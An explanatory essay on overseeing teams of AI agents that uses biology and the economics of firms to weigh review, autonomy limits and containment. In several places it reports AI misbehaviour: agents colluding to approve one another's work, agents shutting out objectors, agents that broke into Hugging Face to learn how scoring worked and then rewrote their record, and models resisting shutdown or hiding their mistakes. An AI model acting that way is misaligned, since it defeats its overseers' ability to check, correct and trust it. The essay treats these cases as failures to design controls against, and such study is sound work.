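| Typical failure | Agents trade approvals or lower their standards together | One blind spot affects everything they check |
| Best use | Frequent checks for small mistakes | Actions that are costly or hard to undo |

Many teams could have peers check routine work and a separate checker re-examine a random sample of what they approve. Assigning reviewers at random also makes private deals harder. If two of 20 agents have agreed to approve each other's work, each one's work will go to the other only 1 time in 19 on average. Random assignment does little if all 20 are lenient because they share the same weights.

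Adding reviewers isn't always worthwhile, and the reviews in Shen and colleagues' software teams didn't close the ethical gap. The average value of a review is

*f* × *d* × *L* − *c* − (1 − *f*) × *a* × *R*,

where *f* is the share of work with a serious fault, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, *c* the cost of the review, *a* the false-alarm rate and *R* the cost of dealing with a false alarm. Suppose 5% of the changes to the web shop have a serious fault that would cost $400. A review costs $3, catches 60% of the faults and raises false alarms on 4% of good changes, at $50 each. It is then worth about $7.10. If the reviewer shares most of the writer's blind spots and catches only 15%, each review loses $1.90.

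After the first review, only 2% of changes still have a fault, so a second, equally good and independent review costs about 16 cents more than it saves. The second review would be well worth having if a fault could expose every customer's password, because *L* would be far larger.

### Signs that policing has failed or costs too much

Several signs suggest that reviewers are missing problems:

- They approve faults that the operator planted, or their comments look much the same whatever the work is like.
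- The same agents keep approving one another, and their approval rates fall when the operator hides the authors' names.
- Records go missing just before a review, or serious faults keep turning up in places no reviewer checks.
- Verdicts become more lenient after reviewers see one another's, or after they learn what will happen to the author.

Others suggest that the checking costs more than it saves:

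- Reviewers reject a lot of planted work that is known to be good, as insect police sometimes destroy the queen's eggs by mistake.
- Agents spend more time answering objections than fixing real faults.
- The last reviewer in the chain rarely finds anything that the earlier ones missed.
- When the operator skips review for a random sample of low-risk tasks, those tasks turn out just as well.

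## Deciding how much autonomy the parts get

How much checking a subagent needs depends partly on how much it may decide for itself. A subagent that follows a fixed script is easy to check, but it fails when it meets a case nobody planned for. One that can change its own plan will get past many such problems, sometimes in ways the operator didn't expect or want. Bodies rely heavily on parts that solve problems for themselves, and some researchers think AI systems should too.

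### How a newt builds a tube

Levin calls the body's arrangement a multiscale competency architecture, meaning that cells, tissues and organs each solve their own problems. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) traces this ability to the single-celled ancestors of our cells, which already had many ways of coping with their surroundings.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe the tiny tubes in a newt's kidney. A cross-section of a tube normally shows a ring of eight to ten cells. When experimenters produced newts whose cells had extra copies of the genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them formed each tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself, leaving a hole in the middle. The newt reached the same result by a different mechanism, because several cells form a ring by communicating, whereas one cell has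 to bend its internal skeleton.

This makes the newt robust but harder to change. An experimenter who wanted a different tube couldn't get one by enlarging the cells, because the cells would compensate. Development is also hard to predict. Shreesha and Levin (2023), in *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, point out that biologists have the complete genomes of the frog and the axolotl. Yet nobody can tell from them whether an embryo made of half frog and half axolotl cells would grow legs, as a young axolotl does and a tadpole doesn't.

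The same trade-off appears in a much simpler system than a newt. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied rows of 100 numbers that had to be sorted. Normally one program sorts the whole row. In their version, each number followed its own rule, such as swapping places with its left-hand neighbour if that neighbour was larger. They also "damaged" some numbers so that these didn't always move when they should have.

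The self-sorting rows handled damage better than the centrally sorted ones. Sometimes a row got past a damaged number by temporarily becoming less ordered. But when the researchers mixed numbers that followed two different rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster together, though neither rule included an instruction to do so. One self-sorting method also needed 11 times as many swaps as its central version, though two others needed about as many as theirs.

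### Bennett's Law of the Stack

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett 2024, latest version February 2026) gives a mathematical argument for letting the parts adapt. Bennett measures intelligence by how few examples and how little energy a system needs to adapt, and concludes that biological systems are more intelligent, but only in this sense.

Bennett's theory describes a system as a stack of layers. A language model runs on a software library, which runs on a chip, much as an organ consists of what its cells do. Delegation is about how far down the stack a system can adapt, while distribution only spreads the work. A company can run a model on thousands of chips without delegating anything to them, since an unplugged chip doesn't keep pursuing a goal. Likewise, a thousand subagents that follow an exact script share the work but control very little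 of it.

The theory needs four definitions:

- A layer's vocabulary is the finite set of facts that it can express or bring about.
- A policy is a set of those facts that the system commits to and that can all be true together.
- A completion of a policy is the policy itself or any larger set of compatible facts that includes it.
- The weakness of a policy is the number of its completions.

Suppose the vocabulary for the web shop's password feature has three facts: the emails go out through the existing code, the links expire after an hour, and customers get a second email that confirms the change. A subagent that commits only to using the existing code has four completions, because it can stop there, add the expiry, add the confirmation or add both. It has two if it also commits to the expiry and one if it commits to all three facts, so a weaker policy leaves more completions open.

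Each completion of the lower layer's policy can become one fact in the vocabulary of the layer above. If the lower policy has *w* completions, the upper layer has at most *w* facts, which it can combine in at most 2^*w* ways. The Law of the Stack follows:

weakness of the weakest correct policy above ≤ 2^*w*.

Bennett states it in terms of "utility", which is the left-hand side minus the number of correct outputs. Four completions below allow at most 16 options above, two allow at most 4, and one allows at most 2.

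Bennett concludes that making the upper layer more adaptable requires a weaker policy below, but that follows only when the upper layer has reached its limit. If it has 5 options out of a possible 16, it can double them without any change below. The limit also grows so quickly that it may seldom matter, since 50 completions allow more than a quadrillion options. And a weaker policy below raises the limit without guaranteeing that the upper layer achieves more.

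### The link to free energy

Active inference, the theory that agents act to reduce their prediction errors, treats living systems as minimising a quantity called free energy. Bennett assumes that every future in which the system survives is equally likely in advance. Free energy is then

log₂ *V* − log₂ *K*,

where *V* is the number of viable futures and *K* is the number that the system's policy keeps open. With 16 viable futures and a policy that keeps 4 of them open, free energy is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. Keeping all 16 open reduces it to zero, so under this assumption a system minimises free energy by keeping its options open.

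Bennett combines this with the Law of the Stack to derive a lower bound of log₂ *V* − *w* on free energy in the upper layer. As it stands, the bound doesn't show that a rigid lower layer forces free energy up, although it seems to. Bennett defines the viable futures as statements in the upper layer's own language, which contains at most 2^*w* statements, so *V* can't exceed 2^*w* and the bound can't exceed zero. Free energy can't be negative here anyway, so the bound adds no constraint.

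The argument would work if it counted the viable futures separately from those the layer can express. For example, if there were 64 viable futures and the lower policy had four completions, the upper layer could express only 16 of them, and at least 2 bits would remain.

### Whether adaptability is what an operator wants

The case for weak policies also depends on how little the system knows about what lies ahead. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), which belongs to the same research programme, proves that weak policies generalise best if every set of future correct actions is equally likely. Suppose a system faces 10 possible actions that it has never met. A policy that allows *k* of them stays correct with probability

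2^*k* / 2¹⁰.

This probability is one in four for a policy that allows eight of the actions and one in 32 for a policy that allows five. Allowing one more action never lowers it.

An operator usually knows more than this. The owner of the web shop knows in advance that deleting every customer's account is wrong, so leaving that option open doesn't make a policy better. It therefore makes more sense to forbid clearly bad actions and leave the rest open. When a system should be adaptable, Bennett similarly advises removing constraints that its purpose doesn't require.

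An operator often wants adaptability in one part of a job and predictability in another. For example, a subagent looking for a bug should be free to try anything in its own copy of the code, while one that handles customers' passwords should do the same thing every time.

Fixed rules can even increase variety. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) uses clothes as an example of "constraints that deconstrain". A wardrobe with 10 soft garments, 10 warm ones and 10 outer shells makes 1,000 three-layer outfits, provided that each layer fits over the one beneath. Following that rule takes some freedom from designers but gives the wearer many more choices. A fixed format for handing over results can similarly give the operator of a team of agents more choices, because the operator can replace one subagent without changing the others.

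### When no plan satisfies everyone

Bennett also argues that too much control from above can cause a failure like cancer. Suppose three subagents must agree on a day to release the password feature. The writer is available Monday to Wednesday, the tester Tuesday to Thursday, and the reviewer Wednesday to Friday, so all three can agree on Wednesday. If the operator then bans releases on Wednesdays, no day suits everyone, but the writer and the tester can still agree on Tuesday and may release the feature without a review.

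In Bennett's terms, each part has a set of policies it can follow, and the group has a common identity as long as those sets overlap. Restrictions from above shrink the sets. When the sets no longer overlap, any activity that continues must leave out at least one part. Bennett calls the group that carries on a "splinter".

This resembles what happened in Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancy, where agents stopped emailing the ones that refused and finished the job without them. A deadlock between the client's goal and the objectors' principles could cause that. But the proof nearly restates its assumption, since if no plan suits everyone, any outcome will fail to suit someone. It also covers only groups that carry on, so a team with a standing instruction to stop and report conflicting rules needn't split.

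Bennett says the comparison with cancer is only an analogy, and the biology doesn't support a stronger claim. Elephants, for example, control damaged cells strictly and get little cancer for their size. An operator should worry more about rules that contradict one another than about the number of rules.

### How capable parts hide a bad plan

A subagent that can repair a flawed plan can also hide the flaw. Shreesha and Levin found a similar effect in a simulation of evolving embryos. Each embryo had a row of numbers for genes, and the closer the row was to ascending order, the higher the embryo's fitness. A random order scored 0.5 on average and a perfect one scored 1. In each generation the program kept the fittest 10%, combined parts of their rows to make offspring and added random mutations.

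Some embryos were hardwired, so their score depended only on the order of cells they had inherited. In the others, called competent, cells could swap places with their neighbours a limited number of times before the program scored the embryo. Offspring inherited the order from before any swaps.

Hardwired populations took well over 200 generations to reach a perfect score, while those whose cells could make 400 swaps took fewer than six. But the genes of embryos whose cells could make swaps soon stopped improving. When the number of swaps could itself evolve, it rose from 15 or less to about 470. Within about 20 generations, an embryo's score was uncorrelated with the quality of its genes. The genes of the fittest embryos settled at 52% order, hardly better than random.

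Shreesha and Levin suggest that this explains how planarian flatworms regrow a normal body from almost any fragment despite having very disorderly genomes. They stress that the simulation is a toy model that leaves out most of biology.

Something similar can happen when an operator judges plans by their results. Suppose the orchestrator's plan for the web shop names the wrong file for the stored passwords. A capable subagent notices, finds the right file and finishes the job. The tests pass, so the operator saves the plan as a template for other shops. The operator learns of the mistake only when a cheaper model follows the template and can't repair it.

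Finding such faults by looking at more results can take many runs. If good plans succeed in 95% of runs and bad ones in 94%, because the subagents repair nearly all the faults, the operator needs about 8,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If weaker subagents succeed in 90% of runs with good plans and 60% with bad ones, about 30 runs of each are enough. So it is worth occasionally running a plan with a weaker model before reusing it widely.

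The operator can also ask subagents to record every departure from the plan. In the simulation, once the researchers deducted a small penalty that grew with the number of swaps allowed, the genes kept improving over 3,000 generations and the embryos came to rely less on swapping. An operator could mark a plan down for the extra work it caused. The penalty should apply to the plan, not the subagent, because a penalized subagent might leave faults alone or stop reporting its repairs.

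### Whether a machine can get cancer

Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, argue that present robots and computers can't undergo anything like cancer because their intelligence exists at only one level, and the parts beneath it are passive, with no significant agendas of their own. A cell that loses contact with its tissue returns to the small goals of a single-celled organism, but a disconnected transistor does nothing.

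They regard this as a weakness of machines and propose copying some of tumours' tactics. For example, the nodes of a sensor network could form new groups when the central server fails, much as secondary tumours survive the loss of the first. They also list drawbacks, including tasks that multiply out of control and nodes that drain their neighbours' resources. An operator who makes the parts this independent would gain resilience but risk something like cancer.

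Language-model subagents are passive parts only in simple cases. For example, the subagent that looks up where the web shop stores its passwords receives one question, returns one answer and ends. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools in this way. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

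The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much less like passive parts, since they recruited one another for an aim of their own, but they depended on OpenAI's servers for every step. A cancer cell can feed itself, whereas a subagent can't keep running on its own when the software around it stops calling the model. It would be more like a cell if it could obtain its own computing power or a copy of its weights.

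The claim that machines can't get cancer holds for the chips and for short-lived subagents, but becomes less convincing as subagents gain time, memory, contact with one another and control over resources. An operator can test a system by making an isolated copy and cutting a subagent's link to the orchestrator while leaving the subagent's tools on. If the subagent finishes its task or stops, it is behaving like a passive part. If it starts looking for other agents or more resources, it needs tighter limits.

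### Central control compared with peers

Most experiments on autonomy in agent teams measure how well the team performs, not how easily anyone can correct it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

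In the independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the decentralised teams, agents debated until they agreed. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. The table shows how average scores changed relative to a single agent.

| Task | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
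| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in a building game | −70% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The task mattered more than the structure. Financial analysis divides easily because several agents can research different sources at once, but the building game does not divide as well. A single agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up part of the budget.

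The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The independent teams were also at a disadvantage because their answers were never compared, even by a simple vote.

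Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Many current models exceed that rate on these kinds of tasks, so teams may now be worthwhile less often, at least for accuracy. But the nine models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination. The researchers' statistical model explained 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of held-out cases.

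These results suggest that letting agents consult one another more freely helps with open-ended searches, and that an orchestrator helps when the work splits cleanly. If each step depends on the last, one agent should do the whole task. The scores don't show which structure is safest. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a team's structure had little effect on how ethical its proposals were.

### A thousand agents under tight limits

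A team can have a lot of freedom in how it works while being allowed to affect very little. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents at Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced the company's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and almost no guidance on how to organise themselves.

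The agents finished in 28.7 hours, while the original project took 11 days with dozens of agents and a researcher directing them. The new team used a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. This comparison overstates the new team's advantage, because the team also started with 47 results proved in the original project.

The agents' environment restricted them much more than their instructions did. Each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. The agents could reach only the Claude model, a shared code repository and a shared database, all through one gateway. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

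Separate machines also solved a practical problem. When Anthropic earlier put about 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. This can happen even when no agent is selfish. A fixed allowance for each agent prevents one from using up what the others need.

This kind of freedom suited the task unusually well. The programming language Lean checks every step of a proof, so it matters little how an agent found the proof, and the researchers themselves had chosen the statements to prove. A marketing campaign or a change to a live website has no such checker. Martin calls the project a toy experiment, and its success is weak evidence about how much freedom to allow where mistakes are harder to detect.

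### Setting autonomy for one task

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of giving an agent access into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but wider access means a failure could do more damage. An operator therefore has to assess each action separately, and can set limits as follows.

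1. List everything the subagents can do that affects something outside their own workspace. Leave them free to choose their methods inside it.
2. Find out whether each action can be undone by trying to undo it in a copy of the system.
3. Estimate what it costs to wait for approval, including the reviewer's time.
4. Plant mistakes and measure how many the monitoring catches soon enough to undo them.
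5. Use these figures to decide whether a subagent may act alone or must ask first. Forbid any irreversible action whose worst result the operator couldn't recover from.
6. Decide what each handover must carry with it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests authority, budget, constraints, a record of origin, accountability and the power to revoke, and treats the exact rules as an open question.

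For the fifth step, let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake and *m* the chance that someone notices in time to undo it. *U* is the cost of undoing it, *L* the loss if nobody does, *a* the chance that a reviewer would have caught the mistake beforehand, and *D* the cost of waiting. The subagent should act alone if

*a* × *p* × (*m* × *U* + (1 − *m*) × *L*) < *D*.

The left-hand side is what the operator can expect to save by requiring approval. The table applies this to the web shop's password feature, using invented figures and assuming the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes.

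| Action | *p* | *m* | *U* | *L* | Expected saving from approval | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an isolated copy of the code | 10% | 95% | $1 | $20 | $0.16 | $5 | Act alone |
| Release the feature | 3% | 90% | $50 | $2,000 | $5.88 | $5 | Ask first |
| Email every customer about it | 2% | 0% | None possible | $3,000 | $48 | $5 | Ask first |
| Convert the stored passwords to a new format | 1% | 70% | $500 | $50,000 | $123 | $5 | Ask first |
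| Turn off reset links during a suspected attack | 20% | 95% | $100 | $400 | $18 | $500 | Act alone |

The last row shows why a high chance of error doesn't always call for approval. Turning off the links is easy to reverse, and waiting could let an attacker into customers' accounts. The decision to release the feature is close and depends on the monitoring. If the monitoring caught 98% of mistakes in time instead of 90%, the expected saving would fall to about $2.14, and the subagent could release the feature alone.

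The formula treats mistakes as separate accidents. If 50 shops use copies of the same subagent, one shared mistake could affect all of them on the same day, so *L* should cover all 50. If a subagent hides its mistakes, *m* would also be lower than the value measured in a test with planted accidents.

The value of *p* is the hardest to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of releases contain a mistake, an operator needs about 100 mistake-free releases in a row. At two releases a week, that takes nearly a year, and a new version of the model restarts the count, so the operator will usually have to get most of the evidence from trial releases on a copy of the site.

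## Choosing between an organism and a firm as the model

An operator who has set limits for each action still needs a model of the whole team to help decide where to look for trouble. Someone who thinks of the team as an organism will look for a part that has stopped serving the whole, while someone who thinks of it as a firm will look at incentives, authority and who told whom what.

People have long compared organisms with societies. In 1859, the pathologist Rudolf Virchow called the organism a *Zellenstaat* (cell state), a "society of cells, a tiny, well-ordered state" with its own officials and servants. According to *Organisms as societies* (Oxford University Press), the idea went out of fashion in the 20th century and is now due for a revival, partly because biologists explain bodies as groups of cells that evolved to cooperate. Economists have made the comparison in the other direction.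 Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, remarks that economists who think prices coordinate everything see society as an organism, not an organisation. In that comparison, the organism is the unplanned market and the firm is the planned exception.

### Where bodies and firms differ

| | Cells in a body | Employees in a firm | Subagents of one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests of their own | Almost none, since their genes share one route to the next generation | Many, including a life outside work | Usually none beyond the task, though training or a private instruction can add some |
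| Leaving and replacement | They can't leave, and new cells replace them | They can resign, and the firm can dismiss them | They can't resign, and the operator can replace them in seconds |
| Reward | None for the individual cell | Wages, promotion and reputation | A score during training, and often nothing afterwards |
| Authority | No cell is in charge | Owners and managers | The operator, often through an orchestrator |
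| Reproduction of the whole | Bodies have offspring | Firms rarely have offspring, though rivals copy them | None, unless somebody copies the team's prompts and notes |
| Ownership | Nobody owns the cells | Shareholders or partners own the firm, but not its staff | The operator owns the project, while another company often owns the weights |

Ordinary subagents resemble cells in the first two rows and employees in the row on authority. The choice of model probably depends most on whether the members have interests of their own. If they do, the operator needs something like contracts. If not, incentives don't matter, and the operator should worry about lost information and faults that every copy shares.

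*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) gives an example of agents whose interests clearly differ. After an earthquake, agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company have to get medical aid to the victims. They all want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the delivery company wants to keep costs down. These agents aren't like the cells of one body, and they aren't like the staff of one firm either, because they have no common employer.

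Split ownership also complicates the comparison with a firm. A web shop whose subagents run on a vendor's model is like a company that gets all its staff from one agency, which can retrain them all overnight.

### Why firms exist

Coase asked why so many people work for a boss if prices coordinate an economy so well. He answered that using prices is costly, because a buyer has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Lyons and colleagues compare prices to the signals that bind cells together, but they give less attention to these costs.

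An employment contract replaces many of these small contracts with one. The worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits, and the contract states only those limits. This is most useful when the employer can't say in advance what the work will involve.

Like an employee's contract, a subagent's instructions set limits and let the orchestrator fill in the details. When a tester finds that the web shop's reset links never expire, the orchestrator tells the writer to fix them, whereas an outside contractor might want to renegotiate. But a subagent's limits mostly protect other people from the subagent, while an employee's contract protects the employee by limiting what the boss can demand.

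Coase then asked why one firm doesn't do everything. As a firm grows, each extra job tends to cost more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to use people and materials. The firm therefore expands until organising one more job inside costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm.

Suppose an outside agent charges $3 to translate the shop's emails, and writing the order and checking the result cost another $2. A subagent could do the same job for $2.50 of computing. In a team of five, managing the subagent costs the orchestrator 50 cents, so the subagent is cheaper, at $3 in total instead of $5. In a team of fifty, whose messages already crowd the orchestrator's context, managing it might cost $3. The subagent then costs $5.50 in total, so the shop should hire the outside agent.

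AI could lower the costs of both using markets and managing work within a firm. An agent can compare a hundred offers in seconds, which favours markets, and can supervise without getting tired, which favours firms. So Coase's theory doesn't predict whether agent teams will be large or small. Much will depend on how cheaply a buyer can check an outside agent's work.

### How much a larger team adds

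The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how quickly the returns diminish as a group of agents grows. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports the result: ten times as many agents achieve about as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. In general, *n* agents do the work of

*n*^*λ*

agents, where *λ* is 1 if nothing goes to waste. Ord's range implies a *λ* of between about 0.5 and 0.7.

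In one comparison, a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time. This fits a *λ* of 0.5, since 4^0.5 is 2. At the same rate, 16 agents would take a quarter of the time and use four times as many tokens. If the pattern held for 1,000 agents, they would do the work of only 27 to 125. Large groups are therefore worth the extra tokens mainly when the work is urgent.

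Economists call *λ* the "stepping on toes" parameter, and Clark notes that groups of agents seem to behave much like human teams in this respect. This gives some support to the firm as a model, but part of the similarity may come from how the tasks are structured. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. An extra person or program has nothing to do while everybody waits for the same step. If half of a job has to happen in sequence, no team can do it more than twice as fast as one worker.

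The losses also depend on how the team works. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared an older and a newer agent system from the coding company Cursor. Both built the database program SQLite from scratch, and the better-coordinated system achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Ord's range is therefore best treated as a starting estimate, which an operator can check by running the same job with four agents and with 16.

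### Free-riding in a team of two

Waste in a firm can have causes besides size. Suppose two web designers split their revenue equally, and each hour either one works brings in $40. The work gets more tiring the longer it goes on, so working *h* hours takes effort equivalent to 2*h*² dollars. An extra hour is worth the effort until *h* reaches 10, when one more hour would take effort equivalent to about $40.

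But a designer who works an extra hour keeps only $20 of the $40, and so stops at five hours.

| | Hours each | Total revenue | Effort cost to each | Left for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the pair | 10 | $800 | $200 | $200 |
| What an equal split leads to | 5 | $400 | $50 | $150 |

Both would be better off working ten hours. But if they agreed to do so, either could secretly cut back to five and end up with $250.

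A different split doesn't help. For both to work ten hours, each must gain the full $40 from an extra hour. That takes $80, but the hour brings in only $40. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, made this problem famous, and Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that no rule for dividing up all the revenue can solve it. If nobody can see how much each member worked, nobody can tell who caused a shortfall. Everyone's pay then has to fall by enough to deter each member, and those cuts add up to more than the missing revenue.

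The solution is to let someone outside the team keep some of the money. Suppose an outside owner pays each designer $250 if revenue reaches $800, and nothing otherwise. If one designer works ten hours, the other does best by working ten too, which leaves $50 after the cost of effort. Holmstrom argued that this gives firms with a separate owner an advantage over partnerships.

Under this scheme, both designers may do nothing, because if one does nothing, the other would have to work 20 hours to reach the target, at an effort cost of $800. The owner would also gain from a near miss, keeping $300 if the team reaches the $800 target but all $799 if it falls $1 short. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that such contracts don't generally work if the members dislike risk.

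The problem largely disappears for subagents in training. A reward in training is only a number, so a developer can credit the full $40 to both agents without finding another $40. Each agent then has a reason to put in ten hours' worth of effort rather than shirk, even if the training program also penalises long answers. The credit assignment problem remains. The free-riding Holmstrom described returns when agents from different companies divide real money, because their shares have to add up to the total.

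Holmstrom also concluded that competition between team members helps only by revealing information. If two reviewers check the same code, the operator can compare their results to see whether one missed a fault or the fault was hard to find. The operator learns much less from ranking reviewers who had unrelated jobs.

### Who really decides

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who doesn't know enough to judge a proposal will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends. If the boss is well informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate in effect decides with probability

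(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose each subagent sends a person four proposals an hour, and the person needs two minutes to understand one. With ten subagents, the person can understand 30 of the 40 proposals. If the subagents are well informed 95% of the time, they in effect decide 95% of the remaining 10, or about 24% of all the proposals. With 1,000 subagents, the person can understand only 30 of 4,000 proposals, and the subagents in effect decide about 94%, even though the person has the same formal power to approve proposals as before.

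Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, suggests that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants to outlaw large swarms. A less drastic answer is to send a person only the proposals that could do serious harm. A person making thirty decisions an hour may be able to handle those, but whatever sorts the proposals then has a good deal of authority.

Aghion and Tirole also found a benefit in giving up control. A subordinate who expects the boss to interfere less has more reason to look for good ideas. This benefit is probably smaller with subagents, because how hard they search usually depends on their instructions and training rather than on who has the final say. The main reason to let subagents decide is that waiting for a person takes time.

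### When the employees are agents

Firms rely on staff who want their wages and don't want to lose their jobs. A subagent has no living expenses, so money matters to it only if its training or instructions give it a reason to care. A bonus led o3 to share more information, which suggests that a promised payment can change an agent's behavior, though the bonus may have worked mainly by showing o3 what the operator valued.

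Dismissal is an even weaker tool. A firm that dismisses a careless employee gets rid of that person's habits, and the other employees notice. But if an operator stops a subagent and starts another copy, the new copy has the same habits in its weights, and the other subagents learn nothing unless somebody tells them. Threatening to stop a subagent could make things worse, since some models have tried to avoid a shutdown that would leave their task unfinished.

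Copying also removes the scarcity that gives skilled employees their bargaining power. A firm may need months to find a second good programmer, but an operator can copy a good subagent in seconds. Copying also undermines any rule that depends on the number of agents. If ten agents settle questions by majority vote and one of them can start 11 copies of itself, it can win every vote. A team of copies also lacks the partial protection against shared blind spots that a firm gets from having staff with different backgrounds.

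Employees can also leave. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, argues that asset ownership gives a firm's chief executive the power to set the rules for everyone who works with those assets, and that the right to leave discourages abuse of that power. Owners also know something is wrong when their best people resign. Subagents will usually carry on under a terrible orchestrator, so an operator rarely gets this warning. The operator can partly replace it by recording every refusal and objection, and by investigating any orchestrator that receives many of them.

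### The faults of bureaucracies

A team that copies a firm's structure can also copy its faults. When five people each handle part of a decision, each can truthfully say that somebody else made it. Shen and colleagues saw something like this in their simulated consultancies, where agents with narrow jobs left ethics to others. An investigator can question people afterwards, but the subagents behind a decision may have stopped running, leaving only the record. It helps to name in advance one person who will answer for each release.

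Managers who can't watch everyone rely on measures, and staff then work towards the measures. If the web shop scores its support agents on how quickly they close conversations, they will close them quickly whether or not the customer can log in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were an extreme case, since they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Unlike most managers, an operator can record every message and command. Reading a random sample of complete records reduces the need for simple measures.

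Information also gets lost on its way up a hierarchy. Suppose 1,000 subagents report through three layers of summaries, and each summariser condenses ten reports into one of the same length. The operator then reads a thousandth as much text as the subagents wrote. If a warning has an even chance of surviving each summary, it reaches the operator one time in eight. Bodies can bypass such layers. Infected tissue, for example, releases chemicals into the blood that act on the brain and cause a fever. A team can do something similar if every subagent may send a few urgent warnings straight to the operator.

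Operators may not need to design the rest of the organisation chart. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected that getting agents to work as a group would take careful construction, like building a company, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. But a team can divide up its work well and still have nobody responsible for the result.

### The case for institutions

Several writers in 2026 looked beyond the single firm to the rules and institutions that firms and people live under. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that training a model on people's feedback, the usual way of aligning it, resembles a parent correcting a child and can't scale to billions of agents. It proposes "institutional alignment", in which agents fill defined roles, much as a courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an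 attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles.

They also want AI systems to check one another, much as the branches of a government do. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine an executive-branch AI's risk assessments. People would hold some of the roles throughout.

Part of their case is that intelligence has always been social. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system worked anyway. They also cite their own finding that reasoning models generate internal debates while they work, and that prompting more of this debate made the models more accurate. This is evidence that debate helps with hard problems, but it is little evidence about whether institutions would keep agents honest.

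Evans and colleagues' claim that the role matters more than its occupant also goes too far for agents. If one model plays the judge, both attorneys and the whole jury, evidence of a kind it tends to overlook may never come up. Identity also matters in human courts, which is why a judge can't try a relative. Evans and colleagues partly allow for this by giving the auditing systems values of their own. The auditors should probably also run on different models and answer to different owners.

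In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) worry that well-behaved agents could lose out to agents that ignore the rules. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and the other ten return with a catch, so fewer may turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that aligning each model separately isn't enough. They compare this competition to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in constant strife until they give up some of their freedom to a common power.

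This is a weakness of the organism model. A body's cells rarely compete with cells that follow other rules, whereas an agent on the internet meets agents from anywhere. It matters less for the web shop's four subagents, which deal mostly with one another.

Michael Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, proposes the tribe as another model. Members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and keep up institutions that outlast them, whereas members of a swarm, such as ants or flocking birds, react only to their neighbours. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents in the July incident formed a tribe. He points to their shared commands, their sacrifices for the group, the identity badges they created when impostors began to post messages, and the way they rewrote the record to make their past actions look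 better.

The distinction affects what an operator should do. A few corrupted members can mislead a whole swarm because each member follows its neighbours. A tribe with badges and rules is harder to disrupt from inside, and its customs may survive the removal of its leaders.

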